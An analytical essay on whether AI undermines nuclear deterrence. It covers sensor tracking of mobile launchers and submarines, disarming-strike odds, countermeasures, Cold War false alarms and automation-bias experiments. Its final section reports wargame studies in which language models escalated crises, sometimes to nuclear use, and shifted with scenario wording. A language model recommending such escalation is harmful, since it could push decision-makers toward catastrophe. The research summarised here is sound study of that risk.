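Keir Lieber's history of railways and tanks found little sign that technology causes wars. But in *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its own arsenal. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three ways to protect nuclear weapons: hardening their shelters, concealing them, and having so many that some survive.

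More accurate missiles have already made hardened silos less protective. According to the brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. At today's odds, if warheads fail independently, aiming two at each of 200 silos would leave about two silos standing. States with vulnerable silos therefore depend more on concealment.

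Lieber and Press think nuclear forces are also becoming harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and sends their data to commanders faster. Submarines have been vulnerable before. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment.

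The brief also gives a reason to doubt that political restraint would help much. Modern conventional war requires the same sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces, so Washington will keep improving them whether or not it wants a better counterforce capability. But Lieber and Press accept that states can still protect their arsenals. They expect the most powerful states to succeed and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle.

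Critics dispute how far Lieber and Press's argument extends. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object that it gives no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues more broadly that mobility, ambiguity and complicated terrain still defeat detection, and that the difficulty of reasoning under uncertainty puts total awareness out of reach. Lieber and Press could still be right about North Korea's launchers even if the objection about American submarines holds.

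### Tracking a missile launcher

A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. To destroy one, an attacker has to find it, tell it apart from other vehicles and hit it before it moves away.

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 per cent of hours over land. Using weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, they found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year. Commercial cameras are improving quickly, but sharper cameras still cannot see through cloud. Defense One (2026) reports that the satellite company Vantor plans to expand its fleet of ten satellites fivefold and sharpen its images to 20-centimetre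 resolution.

Radar works at night and in bad weather. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received as the satellite moves, which gives it the sharpness of a much larger antenna. In another mode, radar can also detect moving vehicles by the slight change they cause in the frequency of the echo, but this is hard from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger change.

An attacker also needs short revisit times, the gaps between successive looks at the same place. Suppose a launcher can travel at 60 kilometres per hour and a satellite last detected it 30 minutes ago. It may now be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the last sighting was five minutes ago, the radius is five kilometres and the area about 79 square kilometres. Making the gap six times shorter makes the area 36 times smaller, because the area grows with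 the square of the time. Rivers, slopes and a shortage of good roads would shrink both areas.

Keeping the gaps between observations short requires many satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites. It would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such satellites cover ground about 100 times more slowly than the large ones in the study, so about 2,100 of them would be needed to cover ground at the same rate as the 21 large ones. They would cost $10.5 billion to $21 billion, before launch and running costs. That is expensive, but a large military power could afford it. The larger number of satellites would also pass overhead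 more often.

AI helps most with images. Comparing old and new images, which helps verify arms agreements, also works with radar and can pick up tiny changes. An article from the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, describes how radar comparison reveals that vehicles have disturbed the roads into a nuclear site, which an ordinary photograph would not show. Software can also direct a sharper sensor to a suspicious spot while a vehicle is still there.

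Recognition is difficult because launchers are rare. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 200,000 lorries, and a program spots 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. It flags 95 launchers and 2,000 lorries, so fewer than one alert in 20 is correct.

Suppose a different kind of sensor with the same error rates is added, and only vehicles that both sensors flag are counted. If their errors are unrelated, about 90 launchers and 20 lorries remain, so most alerts are right. This is the best argument in the seekers' favour, and The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* makes a version of it, arguing that an army that could once rely on darkness, bad weather or camouflage must now defeat several kinds of sensor at once. But the calculation fails if one disguise fools both sensors. A launcher built to look like a lorry may pass for one in both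 a photograph and a radar image.

Another danger is that a program can be wrong while reporting high confidence. In a US Air Force experiment, engineers trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Such an error could lead a commander to believe that a disarming strike would work when it would fail.

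Even if AI recognised every launcher perfectly, the launchers could move before the attacker's missiles arrived. Intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to reach their targets, according to Fetter and Sankaran. In 20 minutes, the launcher in the example could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres, even if a satellite saw it at the moment the attacker fired. The attacker could cover the area with warheads, but would need up to a dozen for each launcher confined to a single road and several dozen for each launcher with a choice of roads or open country. At three dozen each, 100 launchers would require 3,600 warheads, close to the American stockpile of roughly 3,700.

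An attacker could instead send new coordinates to its missiles in flight. The United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability, because an enemy might block the signal or even divert the warhead. AI cannot remove the delay. It could learn which roads and shelters crews prefer and guess where a launcher will go next, but crews can change their habits.

### Searching for a submarine

Navies mainly find submarines by sound. Underwater microphones pick up the noise of engines, pumps and propellers, and analysts try to separate it from the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. A searcher can also send out a pulse of sound and listen for the echo, but the pulse reveals the searcher's position. Machine learning could help pick out a faint, regular hum in a long recording, but only if the microphones have recorded it, and a modern missile submarine moving slowly makes very little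 noise.

Some researchers have hoped to detect submarines from space by the waves they raise. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a fast, shallow submarine lifts the surface by 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect this in its sharpest mode, but only if its operators already knew where to point it. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a typical way to stay hidden, a submarine raises no detectable waves, so better software could not find it by this method.

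A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms or electric currents to measure very weak fields, could in theory detect this from a few kilometres away. Natural changes in the field are far larger than the signal, so detection would require arrays of sensors and software to cancel the noise. AI might help with that, but the range would still be short.

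American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran suppose that a reliable sensor can detect a submarine 5 kilometres away. A drone aircraft flying at 120 kilometres per hour would then sweep a strip 10 kilometres wide, or 28,800 square kilometres a day. Searching the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 such aircraft in the air at all times, or 100,000 slower underwater drones. Fetter and Sankaran compare these numbers with all the commercial aircraft in flight and all the ships at sea at any moment. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be more than 200 kilometres away by the next day's search.

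Given these figures, AI is very unlikely to reveal submarines across the whole ocean soon, but an attacker may not need to search all of it. Submarines with shorter-range missiles are confined to a smaller area, and some must pass through narrow waters such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where a line of sensors could detect them. A navy could also wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it leaves.

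Underwater drones might do this more cheaply than crewed submarines. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has tested a long-range drone named Manta Ray, and better AI could let such drones search and work together without constant orders. But Fetter and Sankaran doubt that any drone without nuclear power could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. A submarine could also release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys. Nobody has yet shown publicly that drones can keep track of a quiet submarine on patrol.

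### The odds of destroying every weapon

An attacker who finds most of a rival's nuclear weapons could still face retaliation from the rest. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attack destroys each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. On average, five launchers would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. A 95 per cent success rate would be excellent in a conventional war, but here it would almost certainly leave the rival with some nuclear weapons.

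The result depends heavily on launchers failing independently, and one fault can affect many of them at once. Suppose every launcher receives its orders over the same link, and the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of cutting it. The expected number of survivors is still five, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6 per cent to about 30 per cent, because the surviving crews may never receive an order. Adding a spare link with a separate, independent 30 per cent chance of being cut lowers that chance to about 10 per cent. Protecting communications may therefore do more for deterrence than building extra launchers.

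Shared faults can also affect the attacker. Suppose all its sightings pass through one data network, which has a 95 per cent chance of working. If the network works, the attack destroys all 100 launchers, and if it fails, the attack destroys none. Each launcher still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction and the expected number of survivors is still five, so an estimate of average losses would not distinguish this attack from the earlier one. But the chance that no launcher survives is now 95 per cent, and in the other 5 per cent of cases the whole force retaliates.

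One side of the debate, which *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies calls optimistic, argues that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small probability of nuclear retaliation is enough to put off an attacker. This is persuasive when a government is choosing between attack and peace. It is less so when the government thinks it is about to be attacked anyway, because the reciprocal fear of surprise attack gives it more to lose by waiting.

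Missile defence could also improve the odds of a successful disarming strike by intercepting missiles that survive it. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 assessment by the independent writer Pimpale, considers missile defence essential to any such success and calls current defences grossly inadequate. According to the assessment, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If five single-warhead missiles survived and the defender fired four interceptors at each, the chance of at least one missile getting through would be about 19 per cent, assuming independent failures and no decoys.

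Pimpale argues that AI could matter mainly by making known technology cheaper and faster to build. Radar constellations, better guidance and space-based interceptors are now too expensive or slow to build in the necessary numbers. AI that automated much of the design work might change that by the mid-2030s and let a country with a large enough lead achieve a disarming capability within two to five years. This scenario assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace and that savings in design carry over to factories and rocket launches. Pimpale acknowledges that the need for physical experiments would eventually limit the gains.

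The assessment also suggests that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest to carry out, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons whose locations are known. The attacker would need to find only the few submarines at sea. In a crisis, launchers disperse and become much harder to find. A country can make its force far more survivable by keeping more launchers or submarines on patrol, but this costs money and adds wear to the equipment, and a sudden dispersal can alarm its rival.

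### How the hiders can respond

A state hiding its weapons can use decoys that imitate them, or disguise the weapons as something ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that no satellite image, however sharp, could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. Disguise also makes arms control harder, because inspectors couldn't count the launchers either.

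Jamming disrupts radar with noise. Crews can use buried cables or very short transmissions to avoid detection by satellites that pick up radio signals. They can also hide among false signals, and AI could generate traffic for hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one.

Small changes to a picture, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make an image-recognition program misidentify what it shows. Changes that fool one program often fool others, so a country hiding its nuclear forces can develop the changes on a substitute without seeing the real software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this kind of deception. Most of this research uses digital images, and a pattern that works from every angle and in all light is harder to paint on a lorry. Radar images are a further difficulty for the country hiding its forces. But a state planning to strike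 those forces cannot be sure in advance that its program will resist every trick.

Tunnels hide a launcher from every kind of satellite sensor. According to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, North Korea's missile bases almost always include underground facilities for launchers, missiles and warheads. An attacker can still watch the entrances or try to collapse them, so tunnels protect best when they have several exits. A larger arsenal also makes it more likely that some launchers survive. With 400 launchers, each with the same 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survives falls to about one in 800 million. Shared faults would again raise that chance, and rivals may respond by enlarging their own arsenals.

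Geist expects AI to help states hide their nuclear forces as well as find them. His "fog-of-war machines" would use AI to confuse an enemy's picture of the battlefield. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could adapt faster than the defender and overcome each new countermeasure. This might work in a long contest, but a disarming strike has to succeed the first time. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and confused the Patriot defence system, even though nobody had designed them to do so. Engineers had to make 11 software changes before Patriot worked properly, and a nuclear attacker would not get the chance to make such corrections.

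The countermeasures favour large, rich countries with room to hide their weapons. A small country can dig tunnels and build decoys, but it has fewer roads, fewer submarines and probably less knowledge of what its rival's sensors can detect.

### What leaders believe about their weapons

A government that fears its hidden nuclear forces can be found may move towards launching on warning or building more warheads, even if the fear is mistaken. The danger grows if a rival's leaders make the same mistake, because they may then think a disarming strike would work.

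Horowitz describes a pattern that could produce such errors. People often overestimate how well a new technology works during a "hype period," and sometimes underestimate it later, during a "trust gap." The hype period could encourage an attacker and frighten a defender. During a trust gap, a defender might do too little to protect weapons that its rival had learned to find.

Russia and China have already voiced concern publicly, jointly condemning in 2022 American plans to combine missile defence with "high-precision non-nuclear weapons for disarming strikes". The statement may be partly propaganda, and it does not prove that either government thinks its forces are vulnerable. Fetter and Sankaran expect a capable country to be able to defeat constant surveillance, but they are unsure whether its leaders would consider decoys and concealment enough or also want more nuclear weapons. Geist's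 *Deterrence under uncertainty* likewise argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

It is difficult for a navy to show publicly that its submarines are well hidden, because the best evidence would also help rivals look for them. The navy can more easily reassure its own government by trying to find its own submarines with its best equipment.

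### The evidence that would settle the dispute

A convincing test on land would have one team hide launchers with every decoy, tunnel and jammer available, while another hunted them for weeks without knowing how they were hidden. Judges would record how many launchers the hunters could locate at the same moment, how old each sighting was, how many false targets they reported and whether their misses had a common cause. Lieber and Press would have strong support if the hunters kept up-to-date positions on nearly all the launchers even after they dispersed. The result would strongly support the sceptics if several launchers always remained hidden, for unrelated reasons. At sea, the equivalent evidence would be how often rivals had detected submarines on patrol and how long they had followed them.

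Governments keep any ability to track submarines secret, because a rival that learned of it would change its boats or routes. The rival may not know that anyone has followed its submarines. The lack of public evidence that anyone can track modern missile submarines is therefore only weak evidence that nobody can.

Fetter and Sankaran point out that even an attacker's own intelligence officers, with access to secret information, cannot know how well their software would work against a country's full set of countermeasures, because that country may not use them all in peacetime exercises. Outsiders can count radar satellites and measure revisit times to see how quickly gaps in coverage are shrinking, but they cannot observe how well a program recognises a launcher whose crew is trying to fool it.

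## Whether people can check a machine's warning in time

The view that political choices decide nuclear risk assumes that a person can overrule a machine that is wrong. A leader may keep the sole right to order a launch, but this prevents a mistaken launch only if somebody notices the machine's error in time. Evidence on whether people notice such errors comes from past false alarms and from experiments in which people take advice from software.

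### Five false alarms and how people caught them

The alarm that a bear set off at Duluth in October 1962 involved no computer. A wiring mistake turned it into a signal for war at Volk Field, according to Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. The officer who realised the error had only until take-off to stop the aircraft, and he drove onto the runway to block them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*. Each aircraft had a single pilot. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents with American nuclear weapons, notes that in the air only the pilot's determination and training would have prevented the weapon's use.

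On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display, according to records in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012). The false alarm is usually blamed on a misplaced training tape, but the records leave the cause less certain, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers then reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, and neither showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this took six minutes.

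A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false missile alarms of June 1980, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff there phoned NORAD, which had detected no missiles but had no display of the messages it was sending, and bomber crews started their engines.

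All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts. Three days later, engineers trying to reproduce the fault set off the same alarm, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD had by then changed its software to recognise a repeat, but the software did not immediately identify the error, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

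Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, nearly passed on one of these warnings. His military assistant woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the calls fits the June alarm, and a chip that turned zeros into twos could have produced the figure of 2,200, though not 250.

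In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Such missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said he couldn't move and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan", according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed too few. He also did not fully trust the new system, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on cloud tops as missiles, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

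Several accounts add that ground radar showed nothing. But Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radar would have picked up any missiles only minutes later, so Petrov could at first learn very little from the lack of a radar detection. He had to rely on his own judgement of how an American attack would begin.

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a submarine-launched missile that might have hit in about ten minutes. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers dismissed the alarm once the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

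### What the record leaves out

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machine. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, also assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. Sagan thought this too complacent. He called such alarms "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any system that complicated, and criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the system's design. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but was refused for lack of funds.

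Sagan also argued that the same alarms might have ended differently if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts that the United States test-fired an Atlas missile over the Pacific during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when Moscow had no warning satellite that could have seen it. With a better sensor, Soviet officers could have detected the launch and mistaken it for an attack.

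The public knows only of alarms that people caught and governments disclosed. If someone had missed one, there might be nobody left to record it. Even without that problem, five successes are weak evidence that people reliably catch errors. If they had a 45 per cent chance of missing each error, they would still catch all five about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

False alarms can take decades to become public, and the Soviet record is even less complete than the American one. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's assistant, wrote that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". His account was released with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages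 caused by faulty equipment, and its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year.

Less dramatic alarms provide some evidence that human checks work. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America. Only four led to a second stage, which brings in more senior officers, and none reached the third, which includes the president. One of the four concerned real missiles that a Soviet submarine force had fired in training. Duty officers therefore resolved nearly all of these alarms without difficulty, but the superpowers were not in direct military confrontation at the time.

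A precaution taken in response to a false alarm can look threatening to the other side. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. An American official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as his own.

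### What an alarm means in peacetime and in a crisis

An alarm is more believable when an attack was already likely. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack in any hour is one in 10 million.

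Over 10 million calm hours, there would be on average one attack, which the detector would have a 99 per cent chance of catching, and 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1 per cent. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in 10,000 per hour, or about 3 per cent over 13 days. Over 10 million such hours, there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the detector would catch 990, and still 100 false alarms. An alarm would then be real 990 times out of 1,090, or about 91 per cent of the time.

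The last column of the table adds a second, independent sensor that would also detect 99 per cent of attacks but shows nothing.

| Situation | Chance of attack in the hour, before any alarm | After the alarm | If the second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10 million | About 1% | About 0.01% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | About 91% | About 9% |

An officer sees the same warning on the screen in both rows, but should strongly suspect an error in the calm case and has good reason to believe the alarm in the crisis. In a crisis, the chance of attack is still 9 per cent even if a second sensor detects nothing. The second sensor also helps only if it has had time to detect any missiles, and Petrov's radar had not had that time at first.

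These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of attack in any hour. The American system of 1979 and 1980 was much less reliable than the imaginary detector. Four alarms reached senior officers in about 13,100 hours, or one per 3,300 hours. At that rate, an alarm in the same crisis would be real about 25 per cent of the time. Cutting false alarms to one per 100,000 hours would make them 30 times rarer, but each remaining false alarm would be more convincing. This is one reason why M in the earlier calculation of mistaken launches, the chance that everyone misses the error, might rise as sensors improve.

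The historical cases fit this pattern. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early doubt in November 1979 to low tension at the time. Petrov had less reason for calm, since his alarm came three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. But the small number of missiles gave him a reason to doubt the alarm, as the silent sensor does in the table, because a real attack would probably have involved more. This reasoning would have failed if the United States had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

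### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Bayes' rule describes how people should weigh an alarm, but they may trust a machine more or less than it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

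Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a modest background in it, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But they measured how often people changed their answers, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

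*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that counted the mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The experiment compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

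Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the public, including rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, and whether it was a human or a machine made little difference. This is sensible behaviour, but it means that an undeserved assurance of reliability could mislead them.

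Training may explain the gap between the groups, but so may other differences. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so the public had more reason to take advice. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose a military career. In addition, the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

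Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. These rejections probably include people who kept their answer because they already agreed with the advice, since the total of 1,592 rounds for the public is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, or 1,560).

People have died both when crews relied too much on a machine and when they wrongly rejected its output. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to a faulty identification system and partly to crews routinely leaving the battery on its automatic settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they rejected their computer's correct identification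 of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. Crews who are told only to trust the machine less could therefore reject a correct identification, with fatal results.

An 8.3 per cent error rate would be alarming in a warning centre, but several people check each warning. If three officers each had an 8.3 per cent chance of accepting a false alarm and judged independently, all three would accept it about 0.06 per cent of the time. If they all relied on the same misleading summary, all three could accept it close to 8 per cent of the time.

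### How false confidence can build before an alarm

John Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, argues in his article for the Arms Control Association that the danger begins long before anyone considers a launch. Leaders understand a crisis through intelligence reports, surveillance and plans for conventional war. AI may have shaped any of these without their knowledge, and they may be too confident in their understanding as a result.

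Suppose that image software labels a lorry near a missile base as a probable launcher. An analyst reports that a launcher "may have moved". A language model combines this report with two others based on the same image and writes that three sources indicate that the rival is dispersing its forces. The president's briefing then describes dispersal as likely. Some of the doubt has disappeared at each step without anyone lying, and one doubtful image now looks like three pieces of evidence.

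By Bayes' rule, if the briefing convinces leaders that the chance of attack in the next hour is one in 10,000 rather than one in 10 million, the same alarm will later look 91 per cent likely to be real instead of 1 per cent. This can happen even when the warning system works as designed and contains no AI. A rule that kept AI out of launch decisions would not prevent this error.

Shanahan worries most about errors that spread between connected systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A leader could then ask for the original evidence, but Shanahan warns that there may be no time to ask in a crisis.

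He reasons from how these systems connect and offers no case in which AI misled a nuclear decision-maker. Intelligence reports could lose their caveats long before computers wrote them. AI could make the problem worse by producing more reports, faster, in confident prose that hides their common origin.

### Why nobody can measure the error rate in a real attack

There are no recordings of a real nuclear attack and very little data from nuclear crises. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data a central problem, because a system trained on other kinds of crisis may miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. No engineer could establish that a system would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, as the Bayes example assumes.

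The rate of false alarms is easier to measure, but measuring it takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 hours, engineers would have to run it for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a false alarm. Replaying recorded sensor data would be quicker, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred.

New systems also tend to make mistakes that their designers did not foresee. In one mishap listed by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an early radar reported the rising moon as a missile attack. In another, a fire at a broken gas pipeline looked like a laser blinding a satellite. Engineers can correct such errors once they have seen them, but somebody has to recognise each one the first time it happens.

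### Whether training, independent sensors and time restore the check

Supporters of the political-choice view can reply that governments know how to strengthen human checks. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training. Organisations can also change their procedures, as NORAD did after June 1980, when it installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped testing its lines with messages in the format of an attack warning. The Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data.

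Independent data were decisive in 1979 and 1980 because officers could see satellite and radar readings that had not passed through the faulty equipment. An AI system that combined everything into one assessment could remove this check, even if it were more accurate on average. Keeping the original readings on a separate display would preserve the check, as long as officers had the time and skill to read them. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who direct the response.

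Training is harder to maintain when the machine is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. With one false alarm every 11 years, most officers would never see one. Commanders could add simulated false alarms to keep people alert, but simulated data caused the false alarm of November 1979. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

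Scepticism can also lead staff to dismiss a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff who dismissed the June alarms could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. An enemy might create such a burst on purpose. The danger is smaller for a country with secure second-strike forces.

More time would help with almost all of these problems, and Messmer sees it as the main benefit AI could bring to early warning. But faster software could have added little to Odom's four or five minutes. Doctrine can also weaken people's check on a warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear accidents, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans added an option to launch while under attack. He thought earlier plans had put more weight on confirming the attack.

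### The experiments that are missing

No published experiment has tested working nuclear warning officers with the kind of AI tools that armed forces now want to give them. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of sergeants, experienced officers and other branches of the military, and of teams rather than individuals. Their experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has given no alert, as when officers in a warning centre miss a real attack.

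The aircraft task differs from early warning in other ways. Half of the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to be careful, while a warning officer may see only correct output for years. In the rounds that counted, participants could check the aircraft by eye, which nobody can do with a distant missile. They also risked nothing more than a wrong answer in a survey.

A closer test would put certified warning crews in a simulator for many shifts, with rare alarms, some real and some false. Researchers would randomly vary whether crews saw the raw sensor data or only an AI summary, and whether the day's intelligence briefing described calm or crisis. They would count the false alarms that crews accepted and the real attacks they dismissed. Varying the briefing would test Shanahan's argument directly, especially if some crews received a briefing that AI had written from weak evidence.

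Such a study would be difficult to run. Researchers would need about 550 false alarms under each condition to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 8 to 4 per cent. Fifty crews would each have to face 11, so the alarms would no longer be rare. Researchers could spread them over several years, or accept that crews will be more suspicious in a simulator than on an ordinary night shift. Presidents and prime ministers, who would make the final decision, are less likely than crews to take part.

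## What language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises

If staff use language models to draft or compare options in a crisis, a tendency in the models towards threats or restraint could influence a nuclear decision without anyone noticing. A leader cannot check a recommended response the way an officer can check a missile warning against the raw sensor data, because nobody knows beforehand which response will end the crisis safely.

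If language models had tendencies that their users did not choose, that would count against the political-choice view, at least where that view assumes that machines do only what their users choose. Researchers have looked for such tendencies by giving language models imaginary crises and recording what they recommend. Two large studies from 2026 appear to disagree. In one, nearly every game reached the level of nuclear use, while in the other the models recommended using a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2 per cent of answers.

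### The first wargames with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases this ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

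The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same imagined crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options to choose from. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

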